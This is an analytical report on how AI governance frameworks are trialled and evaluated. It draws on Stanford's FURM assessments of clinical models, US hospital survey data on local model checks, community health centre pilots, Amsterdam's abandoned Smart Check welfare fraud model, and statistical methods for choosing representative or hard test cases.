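Stanford's data science team assesses every AI system that anyone proposes to deploy there. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe the process, whose name comes from "fair, useful and reliable models". It has three stages:

- In the first, the team defines the problem, simulates how much benefit the hospital could get with the staff it has, projects costs and income, and interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical concerns.
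- In the second, it works out how to test the model on Stanford's own data, connect it to the hospital's computers and make named people responsible for it.
- In the third, it plans a "silent" trial, in which the model runs but staff do not see its output, then a "loud" one in which they act on it, and finally long-term monitoring.

The simulation matters because an accurate model is of little use if nobody has time to act on its predictions. One of the first proposals was a model to find patients with undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation. In the simulation, adding nurses to follow up the model's alerts helped only until the specialists who see patients later in the process were fully booked.

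After each stage, a committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the report and decides whether the project should go further and get money and staff.

### The first six assessments

By early 2024 the team had completed the first stage for six proposals and all three stages for one. Two of the six had moved towards deployment.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financial projection | Moved towards deployment |
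|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | About 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Improving inpatient records and billing codes | About 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside money | No |
| Detecting a type of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside money | No |
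| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside money | No |

There is little sign that Stanford picked these six to make the framework look good. Clinicians, researchers or vendors usually brought the proposals, and the team also looked for problems by interviewing and shadowing staff. The people making a request tended to know their model well, which would have made the assessors' work easier. The results are hard to generalise mainly because all six projects were at one hospital system. As with Opower's energy reports, more cases at the same site reveal little about other sites.

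Callahan and colleagues explain three of the four decisions not to proceed, all in terms of cost and scale. The heart attack model would have helped too few patients to justify the expense, the cancer project needed full-time nurses, and the sepsis model would have needed a subsidy. The ethics reviewers raised safety questions, noting for example that nobody had tested the sepsis model in a clinical setting. But the published reasons for holding projects back did not include any fault that the assessors had found in a model.

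The six assessments are therefore good evidence of usability, because they gave Stanford's leaders enough information to turn projects down. The FDA's company appraisals and the unfinished assessments in Australia never did this. The Stanford assessments are not yet evidence of effectiveness, because the expected benefits were simulated and Callahan and colleagues did not report patient outcomes.

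### What the work requires

A coordinator runs each assessment, and clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators lead its parts. The team had enough staff to complete one stage of one project per month, and estimated that this meant working on two at a time. By Little's law, the number of jobs in progress equals the rate of completion multiplied by the time each job takes, so each stage would take about two months. Twelve stages a year would be enough to take four projects through the whole process if the team rejected none. The team aimed for three to five deployments a year.

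The assessment is only part of the expense. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000.

They also acknowledge that other hospitals may find the process harder to carry out. The financial projections depended on close work with Stanford's finance department. Only the simulation is available as software, and for the rest Stanford can offer other hospitals only playbooks and interview guides. Stanford's team was a permanent part of the organisation, unlike the extra county spending during China's policy trials, so the results may hold up well at Stanford. A hospital without such a team could not expect to match them.

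### What hospitals report about their own checks

Paige Nong and colleagues published the best-known study of how hospitals check their predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. The response rate was 58%. Healthcare Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient deteriorating or missing an appointment. Of the hospitals with such models, 61% had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

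Hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. The researchers also said in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* that rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all.

The federal health technology office, ONC, published results from the 2024 survey, which had a 51% response rate. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 71% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier by ONC's count. The last two columns below cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

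| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used predictive AI | Checked most or all models for accuracy | Checked most or all models for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| Uses the leading vendor's records system | 90% | 80% | 64% |
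| Uses another vendor's records system | 50% | 52% | 45% |

System membership made a much bigger difference than hospital size. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals checking for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but stayed roughly level among independent hospitals, moving from 44% to 41%. The gap grew from 22 to 35 percentage points.

Independent hospitals are much less likely than system members to check the AI they have, but they also use less of it. Multiplying the columns shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they had checked most of it for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members.

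The newest national figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Of the 2,203 hospitals analysed from the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate, 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, most often to write up notes from recorded consultations. After allowing for other differences, system members were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI, and the fifth of hospitals with the highest margins were 13 points more likely than the rest. Richwine and colleagues did not report on local checks, so the 2024 figures for those are the latest.

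### How far the Stanford result travels

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that only 6% of nonfederal US general hospitals are major teaching hospitals. About half of nonfederal general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Testing a model on local data is just one component of the second stage of a FURM assessment, yet most independent hospitals with predictive AI did not report doing it for most of their models. Probably few of them could complete the whole assessment unaided, so Stanford's experience almost certainly overstates how usable the process would be for an average hospital.

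Hospitals may have low rates of checking even when they are able to check. Nong and colleagues suggested that some may underestimate the risks of scheduling and other outpatient tools, and those hospitals might need persuasion more than money.

Some of Stanford's criteria would also lead to different decisions elsewhere. Its leaders favoured projects that would help many patients and pay for themselves, but in a hospital with 25 beds almost every project affects few patients. Stanford expected much of the revenue from the arterial disease project to come from surgery on newly diagnosed patients, and a significant part of the margin from tests on people who turned out not to have the disease. A clinic whose patients often cannot pay could follow the same steps and find that the project loses money.

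Small hospitals may also have too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. The American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) reports that rural hospitals often lack the patient numbers and technical staff to adapt outside models to local conditions. If a model detects 80% of sepsis cases, a hospital with 1,000 cases could measure that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. A hospital with 50 cases could measure it only to within about 11 points, and if ten of those patients belonged to a minority group, it could measure the rate for that group only to within about 25 points. Even Stanford did not know whether it would have enough patients who were neither white nor male to detect whether the arterial disease model benefited or harmed them.

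The framework was also designed mainly for predictive models. When Stanford wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethics part of the assessment because it saw no need for the simulation or the financial projection. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of US hospitals with generative AI built into their records system rose from about 32% to 61%. In 2024, 40% of the hospitals that checked most of their predictive models for accuracy, for bias and after deployment already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one of these checks.

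### Why a completed check is not a prevented harm

The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data, but not how thorough the evaluation was, what it found or whether the hospital changed anything as a result. A quick test by one analyst and a year-long silent trial would count equally. A hospital that has evaluated none of its models may still be using sound ones that someone else has tested well.

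The survey answers also have weaknesses. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked at least some models for accuracy, 15% did not know, and only about 3% said they had checked none. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who may not hear about every evaluation and has some reason to present the hospital well. For-profit hospitals reported the highest rates, 83% for both accuracy and bias, perhaps because a few large chains gave one answer for many hospitals. ONC weighted the results to account for the size, ownership and other known characteristics of hospitals that did not respond, but weighting cannot correct the results if hospitals that neglect their AI are also less likely to answer surveys.

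Nobody has the national data on harm needed to settle the matter. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice medical harm, but they seldom know that an AI tool played a part in the patient's care. Staff may not know either, or may attribute the harm to something else. Hospitals that look harder for incidents will also report more of them, as the most open AI companies do.

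The survey therefore supports the claim that the hospitals most likely to host a trial differ from the rest in their ability to carry out a framework's steps. It is unknown whether those steps would prevent less harm in a poorer hospital. They could even prevent more, since a hospital with no other safeguards may have more to gain from a basic check.

### Whether hospitals can share the work

Defenders of demanding frameworks can reply that a small hospital does not need its own version of Stanford's team, because it can use assessments by other hospitals, vendors or outside laboratories. The survey partly supports this. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds check their models almost as often as large ones, but independent hospitals check theirs far less often, which suggests that a small hospital can manage when a parent organisation does or helps with the work. Pooling patients from many hospitals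 would also ease the statistical problem.

The ethics questions, test methods and list of known faults in one hospital's assessment are useful to another, but the details of its staffing and workflow are not, and a model's benefit can depend on them. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim et al., 2025) cites evidence that the same kind of sepsis tool reduced deaths in one setting and made no difference in another. Stanford's free simulation software is a reasonable compromise because another hospital can enter its own staff numbers, provided it has someone who can run the software.

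Hospitals most often get help from vendors. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their electronic records vendor. But hospitals that relied on these models were less likely to check them locally than hospitals that built their own, and vendors have an interest in the results of such checks.

Outside laboratories would be more independent, but the main plan for them has failed. In late 2023 leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose founding members include Stanford, Duke and the Mayo Clinic, proposed a national network of laboratories to test models. The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, envisioned about 30. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the coalition dropped the idea in early 2025, and Anderson now calls it a misstep. He said that hospitals were more interested in monitoring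 models after deployment. One of the hospitals with the most resources in the country had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. In October 2025 two senior federal health officials wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund such laboratories.

A smaller testing service did open in 2025, with patient data from Mount Sinai in New York and the Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reported that at launch the service had no models to test and none on the way, and that vendors could decide whether to publish their results. The company's chief executive said that another round of validation "could create waves" for vendors that had already started selling. If vendors submit only the models they are confident in and publish only the good results, hospitals that rely on the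 published results will see a sample that has been selected twice.

### Trials of help for community hospitals and health centres

Gulamali and colleagues argue for regional support, in which experienced "hub" organisations help smaller "spokes". They warn that if regulators require local testing before such support exists, poorer hospitals will have to do without AI. They cite as precedent a federal programme that helped medical practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted them at least partly, compared with 58% of the others. Some of that gap may be due to selection, because practices that sought help were probably keener to adopt. Adopting a records system is also easier to verify than using AI safely.

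The Health AI Partnership, a collaboration that Duke University helps to lead, began testing the idea in 2024 with four community health centres and one community hospital. Two of the sites chose AI tools for writing up consultations, two chose products from their records vendor and one chose an authorised medical device. An independent evaluation was under way, but its findings were not available when Gulamali and colleagues published their article in October 2025. Accounts from two of the sites describe delays:

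- North Country HealthCare runs 13 small clinics in northern Arizona. When Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* described its progress, its trial of a note-writing tool was slightly behind schedule and had not yet begun. The clinics had connection problems almost daily, the records system was about to lose its vendor's support, and the chief information officer and compliance director had both left. Staff also found that they had to fix their general rules for handling data before they could write rules for AI.
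- The Community-University Health Care Center in Minneapolis postponed the predictive tool it had planned and worked on its AI governance instead, as the event page for its talk *Beyond the Hype* explains.

Neither account includes evidence on whether the help made patients safer. They do show that advice from Duke does not remove some obstacles, such as weak internet connections and missing staff, that arise before any assessment can begin. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that each site keep access to a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician to champion the tool and a senior executive, although outsiders could fill some of these roles.

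Mark Sendak, who co-leads the partnership, estimated that at least 90–95% of the country's roughly 1,600 community health centres and 6,000 hospitals lack the expertise and infrastructure for AI. His estimate is far more pessimistic than the results of the survey, in which most hospitals with predictive AI reported checking most of their models. Sendak was also counting health centres and was arguing for public funding, but he may have had a stricter standard for an adequate check as well.

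The five sites had limited money and technology, but they were motivated enough to enter and win a competition for their places. During the 12-month programme, they could also consult specialists from the Mayo Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and a large law firm. A typical health centre would have less enthusiasm and less help, so the delays at these sites probably understate the difficulties elsewhere.

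## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: a well-funded case that failed

Like the delays at the Health AI Partnership's five sites, the failure of Amsterdam's welfare algorithm happened under favourable conditions. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to decide fairly which welfare applications needed investigating. The city followed most of the standard advice on building AI responsibly and tried the model on real applicants in 2023, but then abandoned the project because it could not rule out that the model discriminated.

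Much of what outsiders know comes from an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and the statistics are in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports). Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the records and sent back the totals.

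### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, and an investigation can delay money that the applicant urgently needs.

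Smart Check would replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of its investigations. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since recipients must repay any money they were not entitled to.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

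### How the model worked

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that scores each characteristic of an application separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each one contributed. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. An application that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who first checked whether it warranted their attention.

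The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, a sample selected because caseworkers had already found the people suspicious. Over half of these cases had turned out to merit investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore had to assess a population very different from its training sample. City officials also admitted that deciding whether a past case had merited investigation was partly subjective.

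### What the city did to make it fair

The city left gender, nationality and, eventually, age out of the model, along with proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and wrote instructions to stop staff trusting the model too much. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte each approved the project. The city also consulted university researchers and a council representing welfare recipients. It measured the caseworkers' bias for comparison, which few organisations do.

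The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but warned that this was only an estimate because existing staff had done much of the work.

It also had to decide what "fair" meant. The figures below are for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means the application did not merit investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
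| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

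This choice limited what any correction could achieve. The second measure equals the third multiplied by the share of the group that did not merit investigation, which the table implies was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had equalised the second measure in these data, a non-Dutch applicant who did not merit investigation would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. Equalising the third measure would have left the second unequal. More effort or money could not have removed this conflict, because it arose from how much this share differed between the groups.

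### The tests before the trial

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and traits common among non-Western applicants.

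On the old applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap between nationalities, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the data scientists had corrected only for nationality, and on the third measure in the table, the correction widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

### What happened with live applications

The trial ran in spring and summer 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

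| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, old applications | Reweighted model, live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Neither | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, about as before | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed and now resembled that of the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also mostly led to more investigations, although the aim was to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

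The city's account is more favourable. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts may disagree partly because they count errors differently, since the share of flags that are wrong can fall while the number of people wrongly flagged rises.

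The trial's design may also have contributed. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could judge the model only against caseworkers' results from earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

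The trial was also too small to measure bias precisely. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, the 95% confidence interval would run from women being slightly less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to women being about 54% more likely. A lower rate of wrong flags would widen the interval. The 22% gap could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance, and "inconclusive" may be a fair description of it.

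### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, and the city council agreed the following April.

The alderman had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally. No trial of 1,600 applications could have provided such certainty, and the city did not hold its caseworkers to the same standard. It went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

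Just before the project ended, Amsterdam's audit office recommended discussing with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is unbiased. The city executive accepted the recommendation in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its reply to the office's report on the city's framework for governing algorithms. By then, the city had spent years on Smart Check. If it had settled the question before the trial, it could have calculated how many applications it needed, or whether any feasible trial would be large enough.

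### The objection in principle

The people Smart Check would have scored had opposed it from early on. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

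The developers removed age and some other variables, but the project continued. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Opposition extended beyond the council, however. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study in which benefit recipients remained fundamentally opposed to AI in welfare decisions even when researchers offered them a hypothetical right of appeal.

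Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected on similar grounds. He doubted that anyone should use data about people's past to judge what they will do. He also warned that correcting for nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

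A trial can help settle de Zwart's point about usefulness, but not whether it is right to score welfare applicants at all, and even a perfect result would not have answered the Participation Council. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had obscured such political questions. The city told its elected councillors about the project only in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the trial.

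### Critical-case reasoning

Harry Eckstein's *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975) argues that some cases are more informative than others. In a "most-likely" case, conditions favour a theory so strongly that it ought to hold there if it holds anywhere, so a failure is strong evidence against it. A success is strong evidence for a theory in a "least-likely" case, where conditions are unfavourable to it.

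Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies planning, calls these critical cases. In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006), he describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. The clinic chose one workplace that had followed all the safety rules. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful firms probably did too. If they had none, the clinic would have learned little about the other firms.

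An example with invented numbers shows why a failure in a well-resourced city is stronger evidence about a governance framework than a success there. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a framework can produce fair models in ordinary cities. Suppose also that a framework that can do this succeeds in a well-resourced city 95% of the time, and that one that cannot still succeeds there 60% of the time, because money and skill make up for its weaknesses. A success in the well-resourced city should then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 61%, while a failure should lower it to 11%.

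The second figure holds only if a sound framework almost never fails in such a city. If ordinary mistakes made it fail there a fifth of the time, a failure would lower the 50% only to 33%. Smart Check involved at least one such mistake. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model flagged too many people because the city had set the cut-off score too low, which would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain and therefore stronger evidence against the method, although the size of the trial leaves some doubt about that too.

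### How favourable a case Amsterdam was

Amsterdam was better placed than most public bodies that have used such models. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, compared the two Dutch cities and found that Amsterdam had taken more care, though they could not tell why it had not considered simpler, rule-based models. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their algorithms' impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request.

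The task was hard, however. Few applications merit investigation, the training data came from people already under suspicion, and a mistake could hurt someone with very little money. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, later said it was perhaps unfortunate to start with "one of the most complicated systems".

The failure is therefore strong evidence about other cities that want to score welfare applicants with similar data and fewer resources, just as the FDA's unsuccessful pilot with nine strong companies was evidence about weaker ones. It is much weaker evidence about easier uses, such as the route planner Amsterdam is developing for people with limited mobility.

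Amsterdam also found bias because it tested for it, whereas Rotterdam used its model from 2017 to 2021 without such a test. A simple count of reported failures would make Amsterdam look worse even though it was more careful, as it would for the AI companies that disclose the most failures.

### Did the governance process work?

The governance process arguably worked, because the city treated the trial as a real test, measured the results, and stopped before the model had affected many people. But the data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte had all approved the model, and the reweighted version had passed its bias test on old applications. The city found the problems only because it measured outcomes in live use, and the project ended because a politician was willing to end it.

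On this reading, flagship cases are useful tests as long as the owner can withstand a failure. But that makes stopping Smart Check a success under favourable conditions, which is weak evidence about other places. A city that copied the assessments and reviews without the live measurement could have kept the model for years. After the childcare scandal, Amsterdam's alderman also had strong political reasons to be cautious that a government elsewhere might not have.

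The other reading is that the process failed because it did not produce the fair and effective system it was meant to produce. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case roughly this way, stressing that the city had followed "every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook". The audit office had found that the city's framework gave enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks, but also recommended adding a check on whether an algorithm was feasible in the first place. Smart Check might have benefited from one in 2019.

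If this reading is right, a flagship case is most valuable when it fails, and organisations should choose some flagships that could realistically fail. Other cities should not assume that following the same steps will give them a fair model.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different claims. Smart Check is fairly strong evidence that careful procedures do not guarantee a fair model for this task, but only weak evidence that they will reliably stop an unfair one. De Zwart and the Participation Council would add that a better process would have ended the project in 2022, before the model scored any live applications.

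Other cities can learn from the failure only if they hear about it. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, marks the model as out of use. As of September 2025, however, it still listed the benefits the city had expected before the trial, including that the model would judge applications better than staff, and gave no trial results. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but omits that the council had asked the city to stop.

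## Other ways to choose test cases

Harry Bodaar regretted that Amsterdam had begun with such a complicated system. Most organisers of AI trials start with something easier, for good reasons, but easy cases are a poor guide to how a framework will perform elsewhere. Organisers who need to know that have at least five other ways to choose test cases.

### The case for easy first tests

*Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test products under customised oversight while officials study which rules the state might need. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began one of these trials, in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, called mild to moderate acne "a good place to start" because topical drugs work well for it (KSL, *Utah pilot lets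 artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

The main reason to start this way is safety. At first, nobody knows whether the AI or the rules around it will work, and the wrong acne cream does much less damage than the wrong heart medicine. A serious accident in an early trial could also turn the public against a framework that only needed repairs, just as interruptions at the Freeport desalination plant put off buyers.

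Organisers also learn faster from easy cases. Nolla's patients check in every week, so it soon becomes clear if a treatment isn't working. Many faults in a new framework are also unrelated to how hard the case is. If a badly worded question would confuse 30% of organisations of any kind, five trial cases have an 83% chance of exposing it. Organisers who wanted only to find faults like this would waste effort by persuading five reluctant hospitals to take part.

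Willing partners matter too, because regulators often cannot force anyone to join a trial or hand over data. A reluctant organisation can stall until the trial ends.

These are good reasons to start with easy cases, but not to rely on those cases when deciding about harder ones. Organisers can reduce the temptation to do so by naming, before the trial starts, the harder cases that will follow.

### Sampling from a list of the target population

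Giving every deployment the same chance of selection makes the expected bias zero, however much the framework's performance varies. This follows from the bias formula that Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart derived in *External Validity in Policy Evaluations That Choose Sites Purposively*. According to the same paper, however, most evaluations of social programmes choose their sites non-randomly.

To sample properly, organisers first list the deployments the framework should govern. They then divide the list into strata, groups that differ in ways likely to matter, such as the owner's resources or the system's risk. They draw cases at random from each stratum in proportion to its size. If an owner refuses, the organisers replace that owner with another from the same stratum.

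Strata matter because most trials are small. If a fifth of all deployments are well resourced, a simple lottery for ten places will include none of them about one time in ten.

With so few sites, some researchers prefer to choose them deliberately. *A Design-Based Approach to Improve External Validity in Welfare Policy Evaluations* (2016) discusses balanced sampling, in which organisers look for a set of sites that together resemble the population. This method needs no lottery and allows for many refusals. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues instead choose the few sites whose results would be most useful for decisions elsewhere, judging usefulness by how similar places are and by an economic model of the programme. Using data from South Asia, they found that experiments do not necessarily improve policy choices.

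The table below uses the earlier invented population, in which 20 of 100 deployments are well resourced. Reviewers catch 90% of serious problems in those 20 and 50% in the other 80, so the true average is 58%. Suppose 80% of the owners of well-resourced deployments accept an invitation to the trial, but only 20% of the other owners do.

| How the organisers fill ten places | Expected result |
|---|---|
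| Original selection, which favoured well-resourced deployments | 82% |
| Random invitations without strata | 70% |
| Random invitations within strata (two well-resourced deployments and eight others) | 58% |
| The same, but reviewers catch 60% at the less well-resourced deployments that accept and 47.5% at those that refuse | 66% |

The last row is the most realistic, because owners who accept an invitation probably differ from similar owners who refuse. The bias is worse if organisers use strata but skip the lottery. Vaganay found signs that this was common in British welfare pilots, where evaluators decided how many urban and rural districts they wanted and then took the ones easiest to persuade.

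Most of the work is in making the list, and US federal agencies have already done much of it. According to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), they reported 1,700 AI uses in 2024 and labelled more than a tenth of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Where no inventory exists, surveys can help. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (Olsen, 2022) discusses this approach, and a trial in hospitals could start with the American Hospital Association's survey.

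Lists of private companies' deployments are much harder to compile. A list can also omit the uses that matter most for safety, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Anthropic overlooked its contractor platforms even though it had promised to keep an inventory of its deployments.

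Testers also need permission. Ho and colleagues describe a law school with its own AI governance experts that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The school had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies are better protected, because government guidance tells them to make sure their contracts let them test.

Random sampling can take little work if the question is narrow. Australia's trial did not establish how often officials rate risky projects as low risk. A specialist could independently rate 60 randomly chosen projects that officials had rated low risk. If all 60 of the officials' ratings proved correct, the true error rate for such ratings would probably be below 5%.

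### Choosing hard cases on purpose

A random sample estimates average performance, which is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. For safeguards against deliberate misuse, such as Anthropic's bioweapon filters, the weakest access route is the one to test.

To choose a hard case, organisers name the property that should make the framework hard to apply, find a deployment where that property is pronounced, and write down beforehand what would count as failure. They might test a hospital framework at an independent hospital with 25 beds and no data scientist, or a safety case on the developer's strongest internal model.

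If a real hard case would be too dangerous, organisers can plant faults in a copy of a system and see how many the reviewers find. This measures effectiveness directly, though not very precisely. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults, the catch rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. The result also covers only the kinds of fault the organisers thought to plant.

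Hard cases cost more and put more people at risk. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to the framework. The connection problems and staff departures at North Country HealthCare would have delayed almost any AI project, so a failed trial there would be weak evidence against the rules being tested.

When a framework is tested on hard cases, the remaining bias usually makes it look worse than it is. Success in a hard case is strong evidence that the framework works, while failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, by the same critical-case reasoning that made Amsterdam's failure informative. However, the owners of hard cases have usually volunteered, as the five sites in the Health AI Partnership did, so those who refused may have even harder cases. Testing one easy and one hard case gives a rough range for the framework's performance, but its average performance depends on how common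 each kind of case is.

### Reweighting the results of chosen cases

Organisers who already have results from chosen cases can try to correct them. They group the cases by some property, calculate the average result in each group, and weight each average by that group's share of the target population:

corrected result = sum of (share of population in each group × average result in that group)

This needs no new test cases, so it is the cheapest of the five methods. But it makes the estimate less precise. In the invented trial, eight well-resourced cases represent 20% of the population and two other cases represent 80%, so each of the two counts sixteen times as much as each of the eight. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

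(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = (8 × 1 + 2 × 16)² / (8 × 1² + 2 × 16²) = 1,600 / 520 ≈ 3.1

After reweighting, the ten cases are therefore about as informative as three cases drawn in the right proportions.

For the correction to work, organisers need to measure or obtain several things:

- Results on a common scale, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers found.
- The properties that affect both who takes part and how well the framework works. For AI governance, these probably include the owner's staff and budget, the outcome of its last audit, and whether its managers act on what reviewers find.
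- The same properties for the target population, with the same definitions.
- At least one tested case, and preferably several, from every important group.

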